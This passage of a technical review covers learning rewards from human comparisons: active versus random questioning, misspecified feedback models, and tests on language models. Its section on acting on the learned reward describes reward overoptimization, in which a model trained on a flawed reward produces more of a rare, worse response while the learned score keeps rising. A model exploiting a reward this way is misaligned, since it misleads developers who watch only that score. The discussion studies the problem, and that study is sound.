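R-IDeA's results depend on its settings. With λ = 0.25, it did worse than random questions on the drug problem, and on the first problem after Tang and colleagues added a cubic term to the truth. With λ = 1, it did worse than random questions on the sound problem but better on the drug problem. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of λ and τ to future work. A researcher without test answers from the target distribution would not know which settings to use, and could end up with a larger error than random questions would give.

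### Weighting the answers

A learner that knows the target distribution can correct for an unbalanced set of questions afterward through importance weighting. It multiplies each answer's contribution to the fit by the option's share of the target distribution divided by its share of the queries. Answers about options that were queried too rarely then count for more, and the fit converges to the best-in-class reward on the target distribution.

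*Active Learning for Misspecified Models* (Sugiyama, 2005) shows that standard active learning needs no correction if the model is only slightly wrong. The squared error due to the model must be small compared with the noise variance that remains after averaging, which is about s²/n for n questions and noise with standard deviation s. With s = 1 and n = 100, the misfit must be well below 0.1, and the limit gets stricter with every further question. For larger misfits, Sugiyama proposes a weighted fit, with questions chosen to suit it. *Active Learning in Approximately Linear Regression*, also by Sugiyama, develops this approach further.

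Weighting cannot help a learner that asks only at the ends, because it has no answers from the middle to weight more heavily. Suppose instead that it asks half its questions at the ends and spreads the other half evenly. The target gives almost no weight to the exact ends, so weighting effectively discards those answers and doubles the weight of the rest. The model's error falls to 1/180, but noise now adds 4s²/n. In this example, the learner would do better to spread all its questions evenly, which would halve the error from noise.

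In a more flexible method, options arrive from the target distribution and the learner asks about each one with probability p, which is high if the answer would be informative. Each answer counts 1/p times. If p = 0.2, the learner asks one time in five and counts the answer five times, so on average the option has the same influence as if the learner had always asked. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proves that this works for learning yes-or-no classifications, even when the learner bases p on earlier answers. It reports that Francis Bach's earlier analysis of linear models applied only if the model class fit the data perfectly or the questions did not depend on earlier answers.

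*On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the learner can correct exactly for its unbalanced questions because it sets p itself, but that the weights add variance. Suppose the learner sets p = 0.01 for some group of patients and 100 of them arrive. On average it asks about one of them and counts the answer 100 times. But there is a 37 percent chance that it asks about none of them, and then the group has no influence. Proofs therefore usually require a minimum value of p, as in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026). Raising the minimum makes the weights vary less but saves fewer questions.

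### A loop that confirms itself

When the questions are comparisons, a question's value depends on the current fit, so a wrong prediction can keep the learner from asking the question that would expose it. This can happen in the earlier population, where 80 percent prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and 60 percent prefer A to C, because no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce those votes.

Suppose the learner starts with a survey of AB and BC and then always asks about the pair whose predicted vote is closest to even, a rule known as least-confidence or uncertainty sampling. It predicts that 80 percent prefer A to B, 80 percent prefer B to C, and 94 percent prefer A to C. The AC prediction is the furthest from even, so the learner keeps asking about AB and BC. The answers match its predictions, and it becomes more and more confident that 94 percent prefer A to C. Only 60 percent do, but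 the learner never collects the AC votes that would reveal this.

Here the learner at least ranks the options correctly. If it starts with AB and AC instead, it wrongly predicts that 73 percent prefer C to B. Its prediction closest to an even split is now that 60 percent prefer A to C, which is correct. The learner therefore keeps asking about AC, and because the answers match its prediction, its predictions don't change and it ranks C above B permanently. Starting with AC and BC similarly makes it rank B above A permanently.

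Information gain behaves differently in some of these cases. When the learner is already fairly sure of the rewards, the expected gain from a question is roughly ½p(1 − p) times the variance of the difference in reward, where p is the predicted vote. The table shows the gain from each possible next question after a survey with equal numbers of answers on two pairs, as a multiple of the gain from asking again about either surveyed pair.

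| Pairs in the first survey | Gain from AB | Gain from BC | Gain from AC | Least confidence asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB and BC | 1 | 1 | 0.69 | AB or BC |
| AB and AC | 1 | 2.07 | 1 | AC |
| AC and BC | 2.07 | 1 | 1 | AC |

In the second and third rows, information gain selects the missing pair, because the learner has no direct answers about it and the predicted vote is not extreme. The learner soon corrects the mistaken order. In the first row, the difference between A and C is also the least certain, with twice the variance of the other two. But a predicted vote of 94 percent reduces p(1 − p) from 0.16 to 0.055, which more than offsets the higher variance. Information gain therefore produces the same loop as least confidence and never selects AC.

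If the first survey covers all three pairs equally, a learner using least confidence immediately stops asking about AC. As answers about AB and BC accumulate, they outweigh the earlier evidence about AC, and the learner's predictions move from 64 percent for AB and BC and 76 percent for AC toward 80 and 94 percent. With information gain, chance variation in the answers can decide whether the learner keeps asking about AC. If the answers matched their expected frequencies, asking about AC would always be slightly less valuable than asking about the other pairs, but at one point the difference would be less than 1 percent.

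A few random questions break the loop. Suppose one question in ten is a random pair and least confidence chooses the rest. After 3,000 answers, about 100 are about AC, and about 60 of those favor A. The fit still predicts 92 percent, but the error now shows in the data. Weighting the answers to count each pair equally brings the predictions back to about 64 percent for AB, 64 for BC and 76 for AC, with roughly as much noise as an ordinary survey of 790 answers. These predictions are the best compromise if all three pairs matter equally, but the ones for AB and BC are worse than before.

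### When the system acts on the learned reward

So far, the target distribution has been fixed, but it changes when a developer trains a language model on a learned reward, because the model produces more of the responses that the reward scores highly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the resulting error decision-dependent, since optimizing the reward changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. Liu and colleagues write that accurate predictions on the original comparisons do not guarantee good behavior on the responses that the trained model produces.

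*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) analyzes a learned reward that mixes true quality with a spurious feature that people happened to reward. In its example, a language model gives two common responses, each with probability 0.49, and a rare one with probability 0.02. The common responses have a 0.9 and a 0.6 chance of being acceptable, and their learned rewards are 0.62 and 0.48. The rare response has only a 0.4 chance of being acceptable, but it has the highest learned reward, 0.64. Across the original model's output, reward and acceptability still have a correlation of 0.88, so the reward would look good in a test on that output.

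With the penalty described in the previous section, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηr) and then rescales the probabilities, so a larger η means stronger optimization. The table shows the results for Gans's numbers.

| η | Average learned reward | Average acceptability | Share of the third response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% |
| 25 | 0.617 | 0.861 | 6% |
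| 100 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% |
| 200 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% |
| 500 | 0.640 | 0.401 | 99.9% |

Moderate optimization helps because it mostly replaces the second response with the first. After that, the only way to raise the learned reward is to produce more of the third response, and acceptability falls below where it started. The learned reward rises throughout, so a developer who watched only that number would see steady progress. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with language models, using a stronger reward model's score as the true reward. That score rose and then fell while the learned reward kept improving.

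The density ratio C also describes this shift, rising from 1 to about 50 as the third response goes from 2 percent of the output to nearly all of it. An error that hardly mattered when the developer fitted the reward now determines the result. Gans builds the error into the reward rather than deriving it from a model class, but a fit that gives little weight to rare responses can easily leave errors of this kind.

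The penalty limits this effect. If learned rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than e^η times as common as it was, or about 148 times for η = 5. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes limits on the model's drift as a central defense and also lists importance weighting. It adds that weaker optimization does not repair an unreliable reward. In Gans's example, the third response has the highest learned reward at every setting.

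Developers can also collect new comparisons from the trained model and refit the reward. At η = 200, about 90 percent of random pairs of responses would include the third response, compared with 4 percent at the start, and people would usually prefer the alternative. The refitted reward would then rank the third response lower. But training on that reward changes the output again, and the next rare response with too high a score may not have appeared in either round of comparisons.

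## When the model of how people answer is wrong

If a learner's feedback model, its assumption about how people's answers depend on the reward, is wrong, the learner can fit the answers perfectly and still infer the wrong reward function. This can happen even if the right reward function is in its model class.

### Two rewards, one set of answers

Suppose two people compare pairs of patients. The first values each elderly dependent at 0.3 and answers by the Bradley–Terry formula. The second gives dependents no value, but the number draws their attention, so each dependent still adds 0.3 to the log-odds that they pick that patient. If the two people agree about everything else, they give every answer with the same probability. The learner therefore cannot tell them apart, however many queries it asks and however well it chooses them. Yet the first person would want a hospital to count dependents,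 and the second would not. Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that different explanations predict exactly the same data.

A learner can separate some habits from values by changing how it asks the question. Suppose a person favors whichever patient appears at the top of the screen, adding 0.5 to the log-odds of choosing that patient. If patient A's reward is 0.9 higher than B's, the person chooses A 80 percent of the time when A is at the top and 60 percent when A is at the bottom. The log-odds are 1.4 and 0.4, and their average is the correct 0.9. This works because the learner assumes that a patient's position on the screen is unrelated to the patient's value. The learner cannot average out the effect of dependents in the same way without first deciding whether they matter.

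Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behavior. They show that even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function is compatible with that behavior, given a suitable planner. For example, someone who maximizes a reward R acts exactly like someone who minimizes −R. Whatever the observer then does on the person's behalf, some compatible reward function makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss.

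Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not reveal what the person wants. A short program can turn any planner and reward into their negatives, which produce the same behavior, so two opposite rewards are about equally simple explanations. Some of the simplest explanations are also absurd, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from fixed habit. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake, which behavior alone cannot supply. One such assumption, built into the Bradley–Terry model, is that people choose the better option more often than the worse one.

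An observer who assumes less about how a person chooses can infer less about what that person values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers an observer who watches someone still learning a task. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret approaches zero over time, they can infer the person's favorite action in each situation but nothing general about how the other actions rank. To bound the error in the whole reward function, the observer needs a stronger assumption, such as choice probabilities that rise exponentially with an action's value.

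A different kind of question can sometimes supply information that comparisons lack. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and its own amount of noise. Doubling all the rewards and all the noise leaves every comparison unchanged, so comparisons can reveal the order of the responses but not the scale of their rewards. A developer who weighs reward against a penalty for changing the language model needs both. Asking how often each response exceeds two fixed standards supplies the scale. If the standards are at 0 and 1 and a response exceeds them 84 and 50 percent of the time, its average reward is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 1. If it exceeds them 69 and 50 percent of the time, the average is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

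*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer can detect a user's bias by interfering. The observer sees which options the user picks over time but not how those options turn out. Suppose an option succeeds 80 percent of the time and the user overlooks half of its successes. This user behaves the same as an unbiased user whose option succeeds 40 percent of the time, so no analysis of their choices can tell them apart better than chance. The observer could also make an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with strong confirmation bias, who reads failures of a trusted option as successes, keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures can separate these two users if they already trust the option enough. The same test cannot detect the user who overlooks successes, because that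 user sees every failure correctly.

### How a small error in the feedback model affects the reward

No feedback model is exactly right, so a learner needs small errors in the feedback model to cause only small errors in the reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies whether this holds for demonstrations, in which a person performs a task instead of comparing options. The paper measures the feedback model's error by the KL divergence between the person's actual choice probabilities and the assumed ones.

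Their first result is that a slightly wrong model can lead to a very wrong inferred reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any fixed set of demonstrations, there is a possible person whose behavior is as close to the model as desired, in every situation and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

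In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ sets the reward, which favors low numbers when θ is near 0 and high numbers when it is near 1. The learner sees a single choice, the number 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is actually close to 0, and the person wildly overvalues numbers in a tiny interval around 1. If the interval is short enough, this error hardly changes the person's overall choice probabilities, so the divergence is tiny. However, the example requires the observed choice to fall inside the interval, and the person would almost never choose a number from an interval that short. Hong and colleagues therefore consider the case unlikely in practice.

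Their second result is positive and assumes log-concavity. The logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward's parameters, must curve downward everywhere at a rate of at least c. The expected squared distance between the inferred and true parameters is then at most

(2/c) · (average divergence between the actual and assumed choice probabilities).

With unlimited data, fitting picks the parameters with the lowest average divergence from the person's actual behavior. Let D be the divergence at the true parameters, and let x be their distance from the fitted ones. Because of the assumed model's curvature, the divergence at the true parameters is at least cx²/2 higher than at the fitted ones. Divergence is never negative, so cx²/2 is at most D. The argument uses only the curvature of the assumed model, so it holds however strangely the person behaves. Halving the bound on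 x requires reducing D to a quarter of its value.

For linear rewards, the Bradley–Terry model has this curvature if the questions are varied and the rewards are bounded, but c can be very small. For a question about a single feature, c is the smallest value of p(1 − p) over the rewards considered, where p is the predicted probability. If p can reach 99.99 percent, c is at most 0.0001.

Suppose a person values avoiding a dangerous error in a response at 9.2 and each helpful detail at 1, but slips and picks the wrong response one time in 100. The learner's questions compare responses that differ only in the error or only in one detail, and its model of the person's answers doesn't include slips. The safe response wins 99 percent of the time instead of 99.99 percent, so the learner estimates the value of avoiding the error at 4.6. It estimates the value of a detail at 0.98, which is almost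 right. The learner would therefore choose a response with the dangerous error and five extra details over a safe response without them, although the person strongly prefers the safe one.

On the question about the error, the divergence is only about 0.037, but 2/c is 20,000, so the guarantee allows the estimate to be off by as much as 27. Estimating the person's slip rate along with the rewards would remove the bias, but near-certain answers would then give little information about the size of the gap.

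More complicated tasks can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which moving up is the best action when a reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also tested how the error grows under more natural biases. In three gridworlds, a simulated person moved toward a goal worth 3 points, past lava and a nearer stopping place worth 1, and each move had a 30 percent chance of going in another direction. The learner inferred the goal's value by assuming that the person behaved nearly optimally, but the person underestimated the chance of moving in the wrong direction or cared too little about later rewards. The error grew with the divergence between the assumed and actual behavior, but less than proportionally. The result was similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a craft to a landing pad. The learner had to infer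 the pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or had not finished learning the game.

To test real behavior, Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as its model of the player changed from a near-optimal player to the imitation, and a small error in that model never led to a large error in the estimate.

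For particular biases, these experiments are more informative than the theoretical bounds. In the gridworlds, the bound for false beliefs about the environment is useless because its constant is at least 75,000. But each experiment involves inferring only one parameter. In the example with the dangerous error, the harm came from getting one weight right and another badly wrong, which a test with a single parameter cannot show.

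### Options the person never considered

A feedback model also includes an assumption about which options the person chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

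They simulated this error in four gridworlds. The simulated person demonstrated the best route among those the person considered, and the robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The table shows the robot's regret compared with that of a robot that knew the correct set, averaged over 24 runs for each kind of error. A negative number means the mistaken assumption helped.

| Did the person consider the best route? | Set of routes the robot assumed | Mean regret |
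|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some real options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Added options | −0.04 |
| Yes | Left out some and added others | 0.00 |
| No | Added options | 0.23 |
| No | Left out some and added others | 2.06 |

The regrets in the first two rows cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same route from either of two sets, swapping the real set and the assumed one reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

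The last row is much worse because the person's choice may be the worst route in the set the robot assumes. Suppose a person considers only two bad routes and picks the one that crosses slightly less lava. If every other route in the robot's set is shorter and crosses less lava, the robot concludes that the person likes lava and long routes. A few such cases, the largest with a regret of 24.7, raise the average to 2.06. The median regret was zero for every kind of error.

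Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that the person chose from a large set of options, since this makes the worst kind of error less likely. They drew most of the sets at random, so the averages do not show how often people's actual oversights cause harm. In a more realistic case, the person considered only routes that end at the goal, although stopping elsewhere would have avoided the lava, and the robot's regret was 0.67.

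Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem because the person sees both options. The problem can return when someone skims two long responses and compares only their opening paragraphs.

### Answers that depend on beliefs about the system

People who compare two clips of a self-driving car may be judging what happened in the clips or what the car would do if it learned to drive that way. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff and a longer, safer one. Someone who expects the trained car to drive perfectly prefers the cliff road, and someone who expects it to make mistakes prefers the longer one. Both want the car to arrive quickly and safely, but a learner that ignores these expectations would infer that one of them cares more about speed.

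In this model, a labeler (a person who gives feedback for training) scores each action by the value it would have if the system then behaved as the labeler imagines. When the labeler compares single actions without noise, and a mistaken belief about the system's behavior makes the estimate of one action's value wrong by δ, the trained system loses at most δ divided by 1 minus the discount factor. The discount factor is the weight on each later step relative to the one before. If it is 0.99, an error of 0.1 can cause a loss of up to 10.

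One test of the model used a seven-by-seven gridworld with cliffs. The system took random actions at a fixed rate, and the simulated labeler assumed a rate that could be wrong. When half the system's actions were random, its average return was −7.4 if the labeler knew this and −8.5 if the labeler expected perfect control. The correct belief gave the best return at three of the four rates tested. The exception was a rate of 10 percent, where the average return was 1.5 if the labeler knew the rate and 3.1 if the labeler expected perfect control.

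Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether beliefs change real people's answers. They randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no such video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one. All the drives were legal.

After attention checks and random removals to equalize the groups, each group had 46 participants. Those who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015 after correction for multiple comparisons). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, so if one participant is drawn at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have given the more cautious answers. Neither group differed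 significantly from the one that saw no video.

Random assignment makes it likely that the videos caused the difference. But the checks excluded 113 of the 259 participants, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, so the effect on ordinary answers could be larger or smaller.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labelers about a system's known limitations, or showing them its current behavior as training proceeds. This would also reduce differences between labelers. When labelers differ, no single reward underlies their combined answers.

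### Does biased feedback require exponentially many queries?

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, argues that biased feedback on rare cases can make learning exponentially hard. In the setup, a share α of cases are hard, and the answers on hard cases carry a bias of size b. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is better on hard cases. After n queries, the stated lower bound on the expected loss in the worse of the two worlds is

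(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 2b · log((1 + 2b)/(1 − 2b)).

Here γ is the value lost by acting as if the wrong world were true, and κ is meant to measure how much information one answer on a hard case gives about which world is true. For small b, κ is about 8b².

This bound falls exponentially as the number of queries grows, so it does not show that a learner needs exponentially many. With α = 0.05, b = 0.1 and n = 1,000, κ is 0.081 and the bound is about 0.004γ. According to the abstract, Gaikwad proves a need for exp(nαb²) samples, but n in that expression is already the number of samples. Solving the bound for n shows that reducing the loss to 1 percent of γ takes at least about 800 queries. That number grows in proportion to 1/(αb²), as is usual when measuring a small effect in rare cases.

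Gaikwad proposes a remedy, an oracle that flags the hard cases. Its theorem guarantees a loss of 1 percent of γ after about 4,600 cases. The number of cases needed also grows in proportion to 1/(αb²), so the oracle does not remove an exponential barrier.

The construction has a further problem. On hard cases, the first of two actions is better in the first world, and the second action is better in the second. The answer names the better action with probability ½ + b in the first world and ½ − b in the second. With b = 0.1, these probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4.

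| World | Better action | Answer names the better action | Answer names the first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | First | 60% | 60% |
| Second | Second | 40% | 60% |

The learner sees only which action each answer names, and the probabilities of those answers are the same in both worlds. Gaikwad's proof calculates the divergence between the worlds from whether each answer is correct, which the learner cannot see. The divergence is zero when calculated from the answers the learner does see. The corrected lower bound is therefore γ/2 for any number of queries n, so any learner has an expected loss of at least γ/2 in one of the two worlds.

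The oracle remedy fails for the same reason. The oracle identifies the hard cases, but 60 percent of answers on those cases still favor the first action in both worlds, so the learner still cannot tell the direction of the bias. In this construction, a single hard case with a verified correct answer would be enough to show the direction, because it is the same on all hard cases. Gaikwad recommends independently checked comparisons for estimating the size of the bias, and these could also reveal its direction.

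In another version of the paper, the answers on hard cases favor the worse action in both worlds, so the visible answers differ between the worlds. A learner that knows the answers are reversed can find the better action after a number of queries proportional to 1/(αb²), while a learner that takes them at face value grows more confident in the worse action with every answer. The bias does not require an exponential number of queries in either version. A learner that knows the direction of the bias needs fewer than that, and a learner with no information about the direction cannot find the better action however many queries it makes.

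### A limited number of false answers

A learner can tolerate false answers if there are few of them. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, study an adversary who sees each comparison and its true answer, and may reverse up to C answers over T rounds. The other answers follow a known formula such as Bradley–Terry, and the true reward is linear in d features. Apart from logarithms and a factor that depends on how one-sided the answers can be, their algorithm keeps regret to order

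d√T + dC.

The algorithm gives less weight to an answer when the learner still knows little about that comparison, because a reversed answer does the most damage when few other answers outweigh it. Di and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can achieve a better order of regret in the worst case.

The algorithm requires as input a limit on the number of reversed answers. Setting the limit at √T does not change the order of the regret, so over 10,000 rounds the algorithm can tolerate about 100 reversals with little extra regret. If the adversary exceeds the limit, the guarantee no longer holds, and regret can grow in proportion to T.

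A systematic bias keeps reversing answers, so the number of reversals eventually exceeds any fixed limit. In Gaikwad's second world, 40 percent of the answers on hard cases name the better action. If 60 percent would do so without the bias, then the bias reverses 20 percent of the answers on the hard cases. These are 5 percent of all cases, so one answer in 100 is reversed. With ten features and 10,000 rounds, that is 100 reversed answers, and both terms of the bound are 1,000. After a million rounds, there are 10,000 reversed answers, and the term for reversals is 100,000, ten times the other. The bound then allows an average loss of about 0.1 per round, and more answers do not bring it below that.

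## Tests of active against random questioning

The results so far show that a wrong model can make actively chosen questions less useful than random ones, but not how often this happens. In the most direct test, Keswani and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose values the learner could not represent, and compared two active learners with one that asked random questions. The simulated people answered by making comparisons, as in the kidney surveys, whereas the tests of R-IDeA used numerical answers.

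### Simulated people whose values do not fit

Each simulated person judged patients by 3 to 15 features, each with a value from 1 to 10. In the basic version, the person gave each feature a weight between −1 and 1 and always chose the patient with the higher weighted sum. After 5 to 50 answers, the learner fitted its own weighted sum with a support vector machine, which looks for the weights that separate chosen from rejected patients by the widest margin. Keswani and colleagues then counted how many of 1,000 new comparisons the learner predicted correctly and averaged the results over 50 simulated people in each condition.

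One active learner asked about the pair closest to a tie under its current weights. The other used a Bayesian version of the linear model to choose the question with the highest expected information gain. All three learners fitted their final weights in the same way, so only the questions differed. When the person's values were a fixed weighted sum, both active learners were more accurate than the one that chose questions at random.

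Keswani and colleagues then tested three kinds of mismatch between the person and the model. In the first, a shallow decision tree set each patient's value, for example by checking only whether the patient was over 50. With many features, the information-gain learner was slightly more accurate than the random one after 30 comparisons. With few features, both active learners did about as well as the random one or worse.

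The trees probably exaggerate the problem when there are few features. With three features, the tree makes a single yes-or-no check, so patients have only two possible values and at least half of all random pairs are ties. By the paper's definition, the simulated person picks the second patient in every tie. The learner treats these arbitrary answers as preferences, and a learner that looks for near-ties may collect more of these answers. With 15 features, patients can have at least four different values, and ties can be much rarer.

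In the second kind of misfit, the weight on one feature depended on another, as when dependents count for more if the patient is young. Both active learners could still beat the random one after 30 comparisons if there were far fewer of these interactions than features. More interactions made the predictions less accurate. In the third kind, the person used features that the learner could not see. As the number of missing features grew, accuracy fell and the active learners' lead shrank.

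Missing features that vary independently of the visible ones can act much like noise, making the answers less predictable without favoring the wrong weights. A missing feature that tends to accompany a visible one does more harm, because the learner attributes its effect to the visible feature.

When the misfit was large, active questions mostly lost their advantage over random ones but seldom did much worse. This may be partly because the tests asked few questions. In the earlier example with priority x², the unbalanced questions did harm only after enough answers had accumulated. A comparison gives at most one bit of information, so 50 comparisons leave up to 15 weights uncertain even without noise. The test may therefore end before the bias outweighs the benefit of learning from fewer questions.

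### Changing and noisy preferences

In another test, the simulated people changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some dropped all features but one, some went from one feature to all of them, and some switched to entirely new weights. With five features, the information-gain learner usually recovered. When people kept only their most important feature after ten questions, this learner overtook the random one within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active learners often only matched the random one or did worse for the rest of the test. All three learners kept fitting the outdated answers, but the active ones also used those answers to choose new questions.

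Keswani and colleagues also tested two kinds of noise, motivated by psychological studies in which people answered the same moral question differently on different occasions. Response noise adds a random amount to the difference in value between the two patients. Preference noise varies the person's weights around a fixed average from question to question. The information-gain learner kept its lead under response noise, even at high levels, but under preference noise both active learners only matched the random one at almost every level.

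The two tests are not quite comparable, because the same noise setting has a much larger effect in the second. With five features whose values are evenly spread, a setting of 2 reverses about 12 percent of answers under response noise and about 32 percent under preference noise. Preference noise is also harder to work around. A learner can get clearer answers under response noise by asking about patients who differ greatly, but under preference noise, greater differences between the patients also increase the noise.

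These simulations show that active questions can lose their advantage. Whether this happens with real people depends on how far their values depart from weighted sums, and Keswani and colleagues chose the size of this departure in the simulations. They also violated one assumption at a time, whereas a real person may use thresholds, change their mind and answer inconsistently in the same survey. They call for studies in which people answer both active and random questions, and expect these to be expensive.

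### Choosing comparisons for language models

Tests on language models use real text and thousands of labels, each recording which of two responses was preferred. The active rules differ widely, and some are nearly opposites. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, request a label only when the predicted rewards are close. The greedy rule in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* also uses the prediction's uncertainty. Given predicted differences of 2 ± 1.5 and 0.1 ± 0.5, it selects the second, because the sign of the first is already clear. Asghari and colleagues have 100 small networks predict each answer and choose the pair on which the predictions vary most.

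*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a rule that first picks prompts for which the model's responses are hard to predict, then picks response pairs with a large predicted difference in reward. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compares nine rules, including two new ones that also favor large differences. *CoAct* (2026) uses four baselines: random choice, unpredictable responses, uncertain preferences, and a combination of the last two.

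| Test | Reported result | Main baseline | Source of labels | Could the true preferences lie outside the class? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Better average score with about half the labels | Ordinary DPO | Existing dataset, described as human | Yes, by an unknown amount |
| Asghari and colleagues | Same performance with a tenth of the labels | RLHF with all answers collected in advance | Simulator built on a larger model | The reward could, but the feedback model is correct |
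| Melikidze and colleagues | Same or better performance with a sixth of the labels | Random pairs and existing datasets | Scores from a language model | The reward could, but there are no cycles |
| Oh and colleagues | No consistent gain | Random pairs from the same model | Three reward models and GPT-5 models | The reward could, and GPT-5 labels could contain cycles |

### Where the savings come from

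A method can need fewer labels for reasons unrelated to how it chooses questions. Ji and colleagues request a label only when the predicted rewards of two responses differ by less than 1.5, which means the predicted chance that a person prefers a given one is between 18 and 82 percent. For every other pair, they train the language model on its own prediction as if a person had given that answer. With 32,000 labels, this method averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for ordinary DPO with 62,000.

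But ordinary DPO had already reached 58.6 after 35,700 labels, so the remaining 26,000 added almost nothing. When the active method skipped the pairs it was confident about instead of labeling them itself, it scored at most 58.5, even with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. Choosing which questions to ask therefore produced no gain without the self-supplied labels. A learner that asked random questions and labeled its confident pairs itself would have been another useful baseline.

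Self-supplied labels are risky when the model class is wrong. In the earlier population with three options, a learner that had asked only about the pairs AB and BC was wrongly confident that people prefer A to C. Under this rule, it would never ask about AC and would record a vote for A every time AC came up.

The benchmarks could not have revealed such an error, because they test knowledge, mathematics, common sense and truthfulness, not agreement with the people whose preferences the model is learning. The active method's lead came entirely from the truthfulness benchmark. On the other five, its average was 0.3 points below ordinary DPO's.

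The theory in the same paper covers a different algorithm, and Ji and colleagues say that it does not apply directly to the method they tested on language models. The theory assumes a linear reward and a known gap Δ between the best option and the next best. Under these assumptions, the algorithm makes at most on the order of d²/Δ² queries, however many rounds it runs.

Asghari and colleagues' tenfold saving comes partly from continual updating, because their main baseline collects every comparison from the original language model before training begins. Their online version is a better baseline for judging the choice of questions. It updates after every 64 answers but randomly picks which two of sixteen responses to compare, and it does much better than the main baseline. Choosing questions actively improves the results further, but the tenfold figure does not measure by how much.

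Melikidze and colleagues generated responses to each prompt with 30 language models and used each rule to choose one pair per prompt. They then used the labeled pairs to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the untrained model.

| How the pair was chosen | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
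| Three standard dueling-bandit rules | 0.016 to 0.023 | 0.224 to 0.297 |
| Two new rules favoring large differences | 0.120 and 0.127 | 0.312 and 0.339 |
| One large and one small model, no questions | 0.137 | 0.100 |

With 5,000 to 10,000 labels, the new rules produced better language models than random pairs did with 60,000. But the best language model came from a method that asked no questions. It always paired a response from a large model with one from a small model of the same family and assumed that the large model's was better. A pair with a clear contrast is a good training example even when the winner is obvious, although asking people to judge it would reveal almost nothing about what they value.

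On the reward-model scores, which are more relevant to learning values, the method without questions did far worse than random pairs, and the new rules did moderately better. The standard rule that selects questions where uncertainty is greatest scored 0.297, which is not significantly different from the random result by the paper's threshold. The other two standard rules did worse than random because they are designed to find the best response, and so often compare two good ones.

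Oh and colleagues kept the prompts, training method and number of labels the same and changed only how the learner chose prompts and pairs. They tested harmlessness with three language models and four sources of labels, and ran each combination three times. The active rule had the higher average win rate in six of the twelve combinations, and random pairs in the other six. When GPT-5 mini supplied the labels, random pairs had the higher win rate for all three models, by 3 to 19 percentage points.

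The active rule's largest leads came where some of the random runs collapsed. In one combination it won by 97 to 74 percent, but the three random runs had a standard deviation of 39 points. Preventing such collapses is useful, but three runs are too few to show how reliably the rule does it. Each cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model also took 181 seconds with the active rule instead of 9, though the extra time matters less when an expert has to supply every label. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule, on models with at most seven billion parameters.

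Even with a good rule for choosing questions, the learner needs a good estimate of its uncertainty. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests active and random versions of several reward learners. Active questions clearly helped three of them, but did not clearly help a fourth, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of its network. The paper's own method did equally well with either kind of question.

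### When another model supplies the labels

A reward model gives each response a single score, so labels supplied by one cannot include votes like those of the three-option population, which no single set of scores can reproduce. The judge used by Melikidze and colleagues has the same limitation, because it scores each response separately and the higher average score wins. The labels used by Ji and colleagues may have it too. Their paper describes the labels as human, but the dataset's size and its use in training the Zephyr model match UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model.

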